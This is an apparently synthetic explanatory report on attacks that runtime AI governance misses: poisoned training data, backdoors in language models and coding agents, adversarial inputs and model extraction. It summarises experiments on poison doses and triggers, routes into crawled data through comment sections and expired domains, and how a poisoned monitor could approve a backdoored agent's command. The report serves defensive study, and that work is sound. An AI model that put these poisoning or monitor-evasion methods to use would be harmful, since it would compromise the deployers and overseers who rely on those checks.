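# Attacks outside the reach of inference-time AI governance: poisoned training data, adversarial inputs and model extraction

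## What inference-time governance checks, and what it cannot see

Inference-time governance, also called runtime governance or architectural governance, is the set of rules, filters and monitors that act on an AI model each time someone uses it. It covers the model's inputs, its outputs, and what it does with any other software it can access, such as an email account or a payment system. It matters more now that companies use models as agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

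Some attacks get past inference-time governance. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an input that makes a model give a wrong output or one the attacker chose. In model extraction, an attacker queries a model and uses the answers to copy its behaviour or recover its internal numbers. Rules on individual requests do little on their own to stop these attacks, and much of the work falls to whoever holds the training data, the user accounts and the servers. Platform-level controls are the controls those parties run, such as a record of where data came from or a cap on requests per account. Model-level governance controls what one model may say or do, through its training, its instructions and the checks around it.

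### Training, inference and who does what

An AI model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Large language models, which produce text, are usually trained first on an enormous body of writing and then fine-tuned on smaller, more specific sets of examples. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer requests, and it normally leaves the parameters unchanged.

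The developer gathers the data and trains the model. The host runs it on servers and usually keeps the accounts, billing records and logs. The deployer builds it into a product, such as an assistant that handles a firm's invoices. The user sends the requests. One company often fills several of these roles, and each role gives access to different information. A deployer who rents a model can read every invoice its assistant handles but has probably never seen the training data. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the developer may not know who is using it or for what.

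### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the firm's accounts assistant to pay an invoice that came in by email. Designs differ in the details, but a governed system would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The system checks the input. A filter reads the request and the invoice, looking for banned content, personal data, or signs of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read.
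2. The system makes a first policy decision. It works out who is asking, which tools (other programs) the assistant may use for that person, and whether this session allows payments at all.
3. The system calls the model. It sends the request, the invoice and the relevant history, and the model returns a proposal to transfer a certain sum to a certain account.
4. A separate program checks the proposed action. It can let the transfer go ahead, refuse it, or hold it for a manager. If the model returns only text, an output filter reads the text at this point.
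5. The system writes a log entry with the proposal, the decision and the result.

Recent designs for agents rely mainly on the action check. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an open-source runtime that separates the model's proposal of an action from its execution. The runtime's decision rule takes the proposed tool, its arguments (here an account number and an amount), the current state of the session and the policy. It returns allow, prompt or deny, where "prompt" means asking a person to confirm. The runtime checks its rules in a fixed order, starting with a hard safety list of actions that it denies at once. Next come restrictions for read-only sessions and for the particular task, then the deployer's own rules, then the presets for the chosen mode. If a call matches none of these, the tool's own default applies, which is either to ask or to allow.

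Checking actions one at a time misses some problems that arise from their combination. An assistant may have permission to read customer records and to send email, and doing one after the other can still leak the records. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) therefore specifies a system that accumulates the history of a session and judges each action against it, including how far the action has drifted from the user's request. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) expresses a similar idea as a function that takes the agent's identity, its path so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the step breaks a policy.

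Kaptein and colleagues use this function to show what the older tools lack. Instructions in a prompt make a bad action less likely but cannot stop it. Access control can stop it, but usually doesn't account for what the agent did earlier. A content filter checks the content of a single step. Human approval is useful, but how useful depends on when the system asks for it and what it shows the approver.

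Errico also treats the model as untrusted, along with its memory, the documents it reads and the outputs of its tools. Checking actions is appealing largely because the check applies regardless of what made the model misbehave.

### The attacks, and two thefts that are easy to confuse

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. Poisoning happens at the training stage. Evasion, which misleads a deployed model with altered inputs, happens at the deployment stage, as do attacks that extract information through queries. For models that classify or predict, the attacker's goal may be to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong results, or obtain restricted information. To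 poison a model, an attacker must control some of the training data, but many attacks on private information require only the ability to send queries and read the replies, which any customer has.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker needs access to the training data first, and later has to get the trigger into an input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature needs control of both.

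A phrase like "model extraction by inversion" conflates two different attacks. Model extraction copies the model, commonly by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is an ordinary engineering technique when the model's owner permits it. Model inversion recovers private training data by reconstructing records, or features of them, from a model's outputs or parameters. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of practical case studies, makes the same distinction between model stealing and model inversion. It describes model stealing as choosing queries that reveal as much as possible about the model and training a substitute on the results.

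Taxonomies classify model extraction and model inversion differently. Vassilev and colleagues put both under privacy, but separate attacks on the privacy of the model from attacks on the privacy of the data. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) puts inversion under privacy, with membership inference (deciding whether a particular record was in the training data), and extraction under adversarial threats, with evasion. Both taxonomies keep the two attacks separate, as they should in practice, because copying a model hurts the company that paid to train it, while reconstructing a medical record hurts the patient. The attacks can also require different defences. Limiting how much any single patient's record influences a model can help protect against inversion, but it will not stop a rival from training on the model's answers.

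### Why the checks miss them

Training turns poisoned data into parameter values before anyone sends the first request, and no rule about requests can remove it afterwards. The decision rule in *Agentao* takes the tool, the arguments, the session state and the policy as inputs, but not the training data or the parameters. It must therefore return the same answer for a clean model and a backdoored one that propose the same action in the same session. Until the trigger appears, the backdoored model may propose exactly what the clean one would, and months of logs could look normal.

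The trigger does eventually pass through the input check, but it can be almost anything the attacker chooses. Vassilev and colleagues cite work on facial recognition in which the triggers were sunglasses and earrings. A filter could catch these only if its designers knew in advance that those particular items were triggers.

Adversarial perturbations arrive during inference, so the checks can examine them but have trouble recognizing them. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can calculate its gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would change the output, and use it to find a change that produces a wrong answer. An attacker without that knowledge can find one by querying the model through trial and error. Either way, the altered input stays close to an ordinary one, often so close that a person wouldn't notice the difference. One well-known case that Vassilev and colleagues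 mention is stop signs that a vision system reads as speed limit signs. A filter for forbidden content finds none in a picture of a road sign, and the output check accepts "speed limit" because it is one of the answers the system is supposed to give.

Inference-time checks could still catch some adversarial inputs. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) lists a perplexity filter among the defences that work on single requests. This filter flags text that a language model rates as improbable, so it could catch a perturbation made of strange character strings, but it is less likely to catch altered text that reads naturally. A filter that is itself a trained model may also share the weakness of the model it guards. Governance measures further from the input help even less. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that action logging, tracing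 of an agent's steps and regulatory oversight give no direct protection against gradient-based jailbreaks, which are inputs that attackers compute from gradients to get a model to drop its restrictions.

In model extraction, every request may be acceptable on its own, because the theft consists of collecting many answers. A customer asks for worked solutions to one statistics problem after another, and the model answers as it should. Lee calls a single transaction "almost information-free", because even a prompt that sets off a safety filter could come from a curious researcher or a typing mistake. Keeping the history of a session, as Errico proposes, helps only partly, because an attacker can open new sessions and new accounts. Lee cites a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that three other developers had together spread more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude over about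 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 700 per account.

The leak of customer records also differs from extraction in its final step, an email to an outsider, which the system can refuse to send. Extraction has no such step, because the attacker wants the answers themselves, and those are what the service exists to sell.

### What the designers leave out

Designers of runtime systems mostly acknowledge that some attacks are outside their systems' scope. Errico excludes training-data poisoning and parameter manipulation because they arise before deployment and need model provenance and supply-chain controls. Jin and colleagues list training-time attacks and model extraction among the threats their runtime does not address as problems in their own right.

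*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) sets out the most detailed design. A "reasoning plane" decides whether an agent may act, based on the agent's plan, the session so far and the chain of people and agents that gave it authority. Four other planes, for network, identity, endpoint and data, carry out the decision with equipment the company already has. The system can intervene at seven points in the agent's work. Besides allowing or blocking an action, it can pause, modify, defer or roll back the action, pass it to a person, or narrow the agent's permissions. Tallam limits the architecture to what an agent does and excludes whether the model is aligned or accurate. The architecture therefore blocks a forbidden action that a model proposes but does not address an inaccurate summary that a model writes.

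Lee's table lists the attacks and defences at each stage of building and serving a model. Attacks on the training data include a backdoor that takes only 250 documents. The table gives the defences at this stage as "none" because the corpus is frozen, and those at the training stage as "none" because the parameters are frozen. Defences begin at deployment. This holds only for runtime defences, since a developer can still screen the data before training starts.

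*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) is the broadest study, rating twenty mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary: a developer, a deployer, a user, or a "fine-tuner" who retrains a released model, each at three levels of capability. In 86 of the 240 ratings, Ansari judges that the mechanism does not apply to the adversary, and 74 of those concern the developer (45) or the fine-tuner (29). These two adversaries are largely out of scope "by construction", since they act before the mechanisms start running. The ratings are one researcher's judgement and not test results, so the exact counts should carry little weight. The pattern is more convincing because it follows from the stage of a model's life at which the mechanisms operate.

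Fine-tuning also weakens some mechanisms that do apply. Someone who controls the parameters can train away any restraint the developer trained into the model. Ansari therefore rates output filtering inadequate against fine-tuners of medium or high capability, but notes that controls outside the model can survive: a separate moderation classifier, limits on each account, and suspension by the host. These controls survive unless the attacker also runs the platform.

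Ansari uses "inference-time governance" more broadly than most authors cited above. Ansari's twenty mechanisms include rate limits, verified account identity and the licensing of each deployment. From here on, the term covers only rules enforced request by request on a deployed model's inputs, outputs and actions. Rate limits and identity checks also operate while the model is in use, but they count as platform-level controls here because they depend on records that the host keeps across many requests. A firm that rents a model cannot count the requests of the host's other customers, however good its own filters are.

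A statement of scope shows which problem an author chose to work on. On its own, it is only weak evidence that no runtime system could help with the other problems, and there is a good case that one can.

### What blocking an action can do

The argument for runtime governance is that it can refuse an agent's action without knowing what caused it. A company may be unable to tell whether its model is poisoned or whether an image has fooled it, but an agent usually has to act to do serious damage. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares this to mandatory access control in an operating system. The operating system cannot prevent someone from tricking a user into running a malicious program, but it can limit what the program does once it runs. In the paper's proposed system, if an injected instruction leads an agent to attempt a prohibited action, the system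 blocks the action and returns a policy-violation response.

*AIRGuard* (2026) gives this some support. It compares two ways of applying a security policy to an agent. Writing the policy into the prompt reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 17%. Using a separate guard that examined the agent's tool calls before they took effect reduced it to 4%, but also lowered the study's utility measure from 86% to 75% and blocked some harmless work. The attacks worked through what the agent read and did, and the models had not been deliberately poisoned. Still, the guard did not depend on the model to report or restrain itself, so there is reason to expect some of the benefit to carry over to poisoned models.

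How much protection carries over to these attacks depends on whether they end in a forbidden action. Suppose the accounts assistant has a backdoor that a certain phrase in an invoice triggers, and it proposes a transfer to an account outside the firm's list of approved payees. The rule allows payments only to accounts on that list, so the transfer fails and the log records the attempt. Nobody at the firm had to know about the backdoor or look at the training data. If the assistant keeps trying to pay unapproved accounts, someone will eventually become suspicious.

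Now suppose the finance director asks the same assistant to summarise a possible new supplier's records, and one of the documents contains the trigger. The assistant writes a clear, well-organised summary that leaves out two lawsuits over unpaid debts. Every step is permitted, because the assistant may read the supplier's file and write a summary. The content filter finds no personal data or abuse. A check comparing the action with the request finds that they closely match, because the director asked for a summary and got one.

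A second model could compare the summary with the documents and might catch the omission. But checking the facts is much harder than comparing an account number with a list, and a second model from the same developer, or trained on the same data, could have the same backdoor. Requiring the director's approval does not help much either, because the director is relying on the summary. Once the director approves the supplier, the firm adds it to the list of payees and the payments go through.

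## How poisoned training data changes a model

A model learns a backdoor like the one in the accounts assistant the same way it learns grammar or geography. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) of its training text from the tokens before it. After each batch of documents, the training program adjusts the model's parameters so that it would have given the tokens that really came next a slightly higher probability. In symbols, the program replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L, where L is the loss, which is high when the model gave the real text a low probability, ∇L is its gradient, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

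The training program applies this rule to every document. Suppose an attacker has planted documents in which an odd phrase always comes just before nonsense. Each time one of them appears in a batch, the training step makes nonsense slightly more probable after the phrase. It may also make nonsense slightly more probable elsewhere, but training on clean documents soon reverses that, because the loss rises when the model makes sensible text less probable. The clean documents never contain the phrase, so training on them doesn't correct its link to nonsense. After enough steps, the model tends to produce nonsense after the phrase and otherwise behaves normally.

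Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction, and the condition can be quite exact. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Strings that resembled the trigger rarely set it off.

### What attackers want and where they get in

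Some attackers want to degrade the model so that it makes more mistakes across the board. A developer has a fair chance of noticing degradation because scores on ordinary tests fall. Others want to plant a targeted falsehood, which is a false claim or a preference for one company over its rival that the model repeats to anyone who raises the subject. Ordinary tests miss it unless they happen to cover that subject. A backdoor is even harder to find because the tester would have to include the trigger. The planted behaviour can be nonsense, a false statement, or an action such as a bank transfer.

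The public web is the easiest route for an attacker, because anyone can publish a web page and developers take most of their pretraining text from automated crawls, especially Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, but there is far less of it, and developers often get it from outside contractors whom an attacker could infiltrate. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model treat words of the attacker's choice as negative.

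Attackers can also poison a model less directly, through preference data. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers during later training. Someone who poisons the comparisons can teach the reward model to score harmful answers highly whenever a trigger is present, and the main model then learns to produce them. Developers also train new agents on recordings of older agents using the web. If a hidden instruction on a web page misleads the older agent, the mistake can enter the new agent's training data.

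An attacker can also tamper with a model without poisoning its training data, by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters, before offering it for download. This leaves a company that downloads the checkpoint with the same problem as data poisoning would. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), an attacker could plant a short hidden payload in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model. Even a mid-sized model has hundreds of thousands of them. The same research found that frontier agents can spot the unusual edits.

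*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, covers both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints in the supply chain for coding agents. Either can lead an agent to run an attacker's code on the machine where it works. Coding agents are especially exposed because they routinely run commands. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model may well download the checkpoint from one stranger and the training data from another.

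### Why more clean data does not dilute the poison

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, the largest models would be the safest, because even a small percentage of their training data is more text than anyone could plausibly plant. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents constant while the training set grew.

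The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. Each began like an ordinary document and turned to gibberish after a trigger. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

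To score a model, the researchers had it continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable text is, token by token, and a rise of more than 50 meant the writing had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

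The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the smallest model's standard training run. Their share of the largest model's training data was almost 22 times smaller, and the attack still worked. Keeping the share at 0.0035% for the largest model would have taken about 9.1 million poisoned tokens, or 5,400 documents. A share of 0.1% would have taken about 155,000 documents.

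Adding clean data lowers the percentage of poisoned documents in a training set, but the model still trains on just as many of them. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. A bigger crawl takes in more sites where an attacker could have planted poisoned documents, so poisoning may get easier as training sets grow.

Souly and colleagues planted the German-switching backdoor by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. However, when they packed many samples into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total. The training program takes one step per batch, so packing reduces the number of steps that involve any poison. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number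 of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, but leave this for others to test.

The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to plant a backdoor that made it obey harmful requests it would normally refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether the backdoor worked.

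These findings all concern simple behaviours, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading commercial models. Further training on clean data also weakened the German-switching backdoor, though slowly and unevenly. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant.

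### A backdoor that survived clean training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, and they chose a more dangerous behaviour. Their agent works in a computer's command line, and the backdoor makes it download a script from the attacker's server and run it. Since the attacker can replace the script at any time, they can change what the attack does long after training has ended.

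The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models. They trained each on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. Post-training used only clean data. The researchers first trained the models to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then to favour the better of two answers (direct preference optimisation). Finally, they rewarded the models for commands that completed the task (reinforcement learning).

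After all this, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 samples for 92.7% of the test prompts that contained the trigger. The average success rate for a single sample was 50.9%, and it ranged from 37% to 62% across three separately trained models. Hu and colleagues defend the 32-sample measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who can wait, but 92.7% overstates the chance that the agent misbehaves on a given request.

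Measured over 32 samples, the backdoor's average success rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after clean supervised fine-tuning, and the later clean stages barely changed it. The pretrained model had not yet learned the conversational format in which the agent receives requests, and the planted behaviour appeared much more often once it had. Capability tests did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%.

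The poison's effect depended heavily on its wording. Some poisoned documents were mock conversations in which an assistant reacts to the trigger. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a programmer's note about a routine fix. The 92.7% figure comes from the prose version, and the figure for the mock conversations was only 3.2%. The researchers think that later clean conversations overwrite a pattern of reply, but that nothing in post-training contradicts a supposed fact about how a system works. If they are right, the more effective poison is also harder for a data filter to find.

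The success rate also depended on the trigger. The 92.7% is for folder paths that contain a particular company's name. These paths appear naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker doesn't need to plant anything when the agent is in use. The model also reacted to paths that were not in its training data. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads, the success rate fell to 10.5%, or 1.8% for a single sample.

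Part of that gap may come from the test prompts. The folder-path prompts asked the model to set up a system, and downloading a script is a plausible step in that task. The researchers had removed download and installation requests from the rare-string prompts. They found almost no false alarms on other command-line tasks, but they report no such check on set-up requests with a different company's folder. The poison clearly caused the model to produce the command, because clean models never did. It is less clear how much the model was responding to the company's name rather than to the kind of request.

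The attack's success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% for the folder-path trigger. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but could not afford to train one. The trend is based on three sizes, and the three runs at the middle size ranged from 24% to 84%.

### Two experiments with very different doses

It is tempting to put the two studies together and conclude that 250 documents can plant a command in an agent. The experiments differ too much for that:

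| | Gibberish backdoor (2025) | Command backdoor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Poison | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | About 500,000 documents, 100 million tokens |
| Share of the largest run | 0.00016% | 0.1% |
| Planted behaviour | Random text | One fixed command |
| Training after pretraining | None | Three clean stages |
| Measure of success | Rise in perplexity | Command appears in any of 32 samples |

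Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses. With 250 documents, the backdoor never worked at any model size with either trigger. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts over 32 samples, or 0.07% for a single sample. Their documents were much shorter than those in the gibberish experiment, so 2,500 of them came to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than was enough to make a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish.

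The fixed-count rule may not hold for this task either. With the rare-string trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 100 billion. This suggests that the attack weakens as poisoned documents make up a smaller share of the training data, but the evidence is weak because these were single runs and results varied widely between runs.

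The press has come to treat the figure of 250 documents as a general rule. Anand (2026), for example, reports in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that as few as 250 documents can open a backdoor in a large language model. That is accurate for a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, before post-training, but nobody has shown it for an agent that runs commands.

### From a comment box to the training data

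Both teams put their poison directly into the training data. An outsider would have to get it past the crawler and the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds of doing so through the comment sections under web pages. Computational propaganda means using automated accounts to spread a message, and the paper examines whether similar methods could reach a model instead of human readers.

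They multiplied three probabilities. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced real comments with their own text in stored copies of the pages, and 71.9% of these insertions were still there after software had extracted the readable text. Of those, 5.5% passed a published set of filters for page structure, language and quality. The result is:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

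At that rate, an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 comments into the training data. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who posted only on pages that accept comments would succeed about 4% of the time and need about 6,300 posts, which is not many for automated software.

A real attack may be harder. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, where spam protection might have blocked their comments, and other developers may filter their data more strictly. Graf and colleagues also use 250 comments as their target, but the inserted comments averaged under 40 words, so 250 of them would contain far less poisoned text than the 250 long documents in the gibberish experiment.

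Some kinds of poison are also more likely than others to reach the training data intact. Before training on web text, some developers now have a model rewrite it. In a test, this rewriting preserved the meaning of about two-thirds of planted claims but removed the gibberish attack. Planting poison through advertisements did not work at all, because browsers load ads separately and the text Common Crawl stores does not include them.

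### False claims without a trigger

Graf and colleagues also tested whether planted comments change which company a model favours. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included invented praise for one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. After fine-tuning on clean data, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so most of the effect had gone.

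Larger models lost more of the shift after fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The command backdoor, by contrast, worked better in larger models after post-training. One possible reason is that a preference between car makers affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning reshapes, while a backdoor depends on an input that the clean examples never contain. The two experiments also used different models, doses and measures, so their results may not conflict.

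False medical claims are a more serious case, because a patient could act on them. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack by planting medical misinformation in a popular training dataset. The false text made up 0.001% of the training tokens. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, that would be one million tokens, or about the length of eight novels.

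*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the study, reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8% while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. A hospital that chose a model by those scores would have had no reason to reject the poisoned one.

Alber and colleagues also built a defence that works at inference time. It checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical facts and the relations between them. According to the review, the check had a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 81.3%, which means it caught most of the harmful content and about one in five of its warnings was false. The check requires a trustworthy record of the relevant facts, but no information about the poisoned data. Medicine has such records for many subjects, but the accounts assistant has no comparable database of everything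 a supplier might want to hide.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

In all the experiments so far, researchers trained or altered the models themselves. Evidence from real-world cases is less clear-cut. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that an audit of Common Crawl found content from the network, along with further signs that language models had ingested it.

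The audit establishes that the material reached an archive from which developers draw their data, but not how much of it passed their filters or whether it changed any model's answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found in a 2025 test that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. The Alliance for Securing Democracy attributes this to the articles entering the chatbots' training data. But NewsGuard's statement, quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning pages that they look up when someone asks a question.

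When a model retrieves false answers from websites, its parameters don't change, so a host can block the websites and the false answers should soon stop. Poisoned training data does change the parameters, and they stay poisoned until someone retrains or repairs the model.

Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* relays another example, though it probably involves retrieval rather than training. A technology journalist published a made-up ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, and leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Pretraining a large model takes far longer than a day, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a live search.

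Intent is another difficulty. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* found a match rate of up to 2.1% in the component datasets of CulturaX, a large open training corpus. That is about 20 times the 0.1% share of poisoned data that Hu and colleagues used in their main runs. But states publish propaganda mainly for people to read, and a model may absorb its slant even if no one was targeting the model.

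The Poison Fountain campaign openly targets AI models by asking website owners to add links that feed corrupted data to AI crawlers. According to Red Hot Cyber, its organisers do not believe regulation can work and see sabotage as the only way to stop AI development. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes a report that the October 2025 paper on poisoning with 250 documents inspired the campaign, and that the person who described the campaign works for a major US technology company. By August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a wider online movement that also aims to make future models less useful.

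The campaign appears to misread the paper. Its organisers want to degrade models, and the report says that a few malicious documents are enough to "degrade model quality". Souly and colleagues instead showed that a few documents can make a model produce gibberish after a specific trigger while it works normally without the trigger. Making a model worse in general would probably take many more documents, since clean text would keep correcting the damage. Nobody has published a measurement of the campaign's effect on a commercial model.

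None of these cases involves a backdoor that someone has found in a commercial system. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that, for companies already running agents, instructions hidden in the documents an agent retrieves are often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data. That seems right for setting daily priorities, but it is less reassuring about backdoors, which are designed to show few signs until someone uses them.

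### When a monitor meets the backdoor

After post-training, the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues built produced the attacker's command in response to 0.0% of ordinary command-line requests. A runtime monitor may therefore have no chance to detect the backdoor until an attack is under way.

The trigger may not look like an attack when it appears. If it is a folder path with a company's name in it, it comes from the user's own request, and blocking such paths would make the agent useless to that company. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking the agent's actions. A company can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. A rule that permits downloads only from approved addresses would stop their backdoor. A looser check might not, because downloading and running a script is a normal way to install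 software and would seem to fit a set-up request.

Even when a harmful action is blocked, the people who investigate it can mistake its cause. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, warns that staff can mistake a flaw introduced before deployment for a runtime attack. They might find a strange command in the log, blame a malicious document and delete it, but leave the poisoned model in service.

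An attacker can also poison a monitor if it is a trained model, such as a classifier that learned from examples to identify dangerous commands, rather than a fixed list of approved addresses. If the attacker can add examples in which a trigger always appears with the label "safe", the classifier may learn to approve anything that contains the trigger. The work on preference data makes this plausible, because researchers have already poisoned a reward model, which is also trained to make judgments. An attacker who could tamper with the training data of both the agent and the monitor could use a single phrase to make the agent issue a harmful command and the monitor approve it.

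## Dataset provenance, data screening and backdoor detection

If a company cannot rely on runtime checks to reveal a backdoor, it has to look for one before deploying the model. It can check where the training data came from, screen the data for anything suspicious, train in a way that limits the influence of a few bad records, and test the finished model.

### Recording where data came from

Dataset provenance is a verifiable record of where training data came from, who changed it and which version the developer used. It starts with a source record for each item, such as its web address, collection date and the contractor who supplied it. A source record alone doesn't prove where an item came from, so the other parts of provenance provide ways to check it.

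A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single pixel in an image gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore recompute the hash after a download to check whether the file has changed.

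Someone who can alter the files may also be able to alter the list of hashes, so the dataset's maintainer signs each version of the list with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the list came from the key's holder and has not been changed since it was signed. Access logs record who read or edited the data and when, so an investigator who finds a bad record can trace it to an account and see what else that account changed.

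A bill of materials lists everything that went into a model, including the dataset versions, the starting checkpoint and the training code, with a hash for each. Software companies already keep such lists for their programs, and two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. The list is most useful after a problem is discovered. If a public collection of invoices turns out to contain poisoned data, the firm with the accounts assistant can check whether its model used the affected version.

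### An image that changes after its listing

The maintainers of many image datasets publish a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images, for reasons of storage, privacy and copyright. Each developer then downloads the pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an attacker could exploit the delay between listing and download. They called the attack split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address.

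Suppose a maintainer lists a photograph with the caption "a stop sign at a junction" and publishes its hash. The owner of the website hosting the photograph later stops paying for the domain name, and an attacker buys it and puts a picture of a speed limit sign at the same address. A developer who checks the downloaded picture against the published hash will find a mismatch and discard the picture, but one who skips the check will train a model on a speed limit sign labelled as a stop sign.

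Hashing doesn't detect the poisoned image if the attacker owned the website all along and the picture was already a speed limit sign when the maintainer first found it. The maintainer hashes the wrong picture and signs the list in good faith, so every later download matches the hash and passes every check.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images, by buying expired domains for about $60 a year. In a simulated attack, they replaced only 1,000 images in a local copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. Attacks intended to make a safety filter treat a harmless picture as obscene succeeded more than 90% of the time.

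The $60 figure is for whichever images are cheapest. The simulated attack needed images with suitable captions, so the researchers budgeted $1,000 for the domains, which an individual could still afford. They also bought some of the expired domains, logged the traffic, and counted more than 800 downloads of the datasets that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

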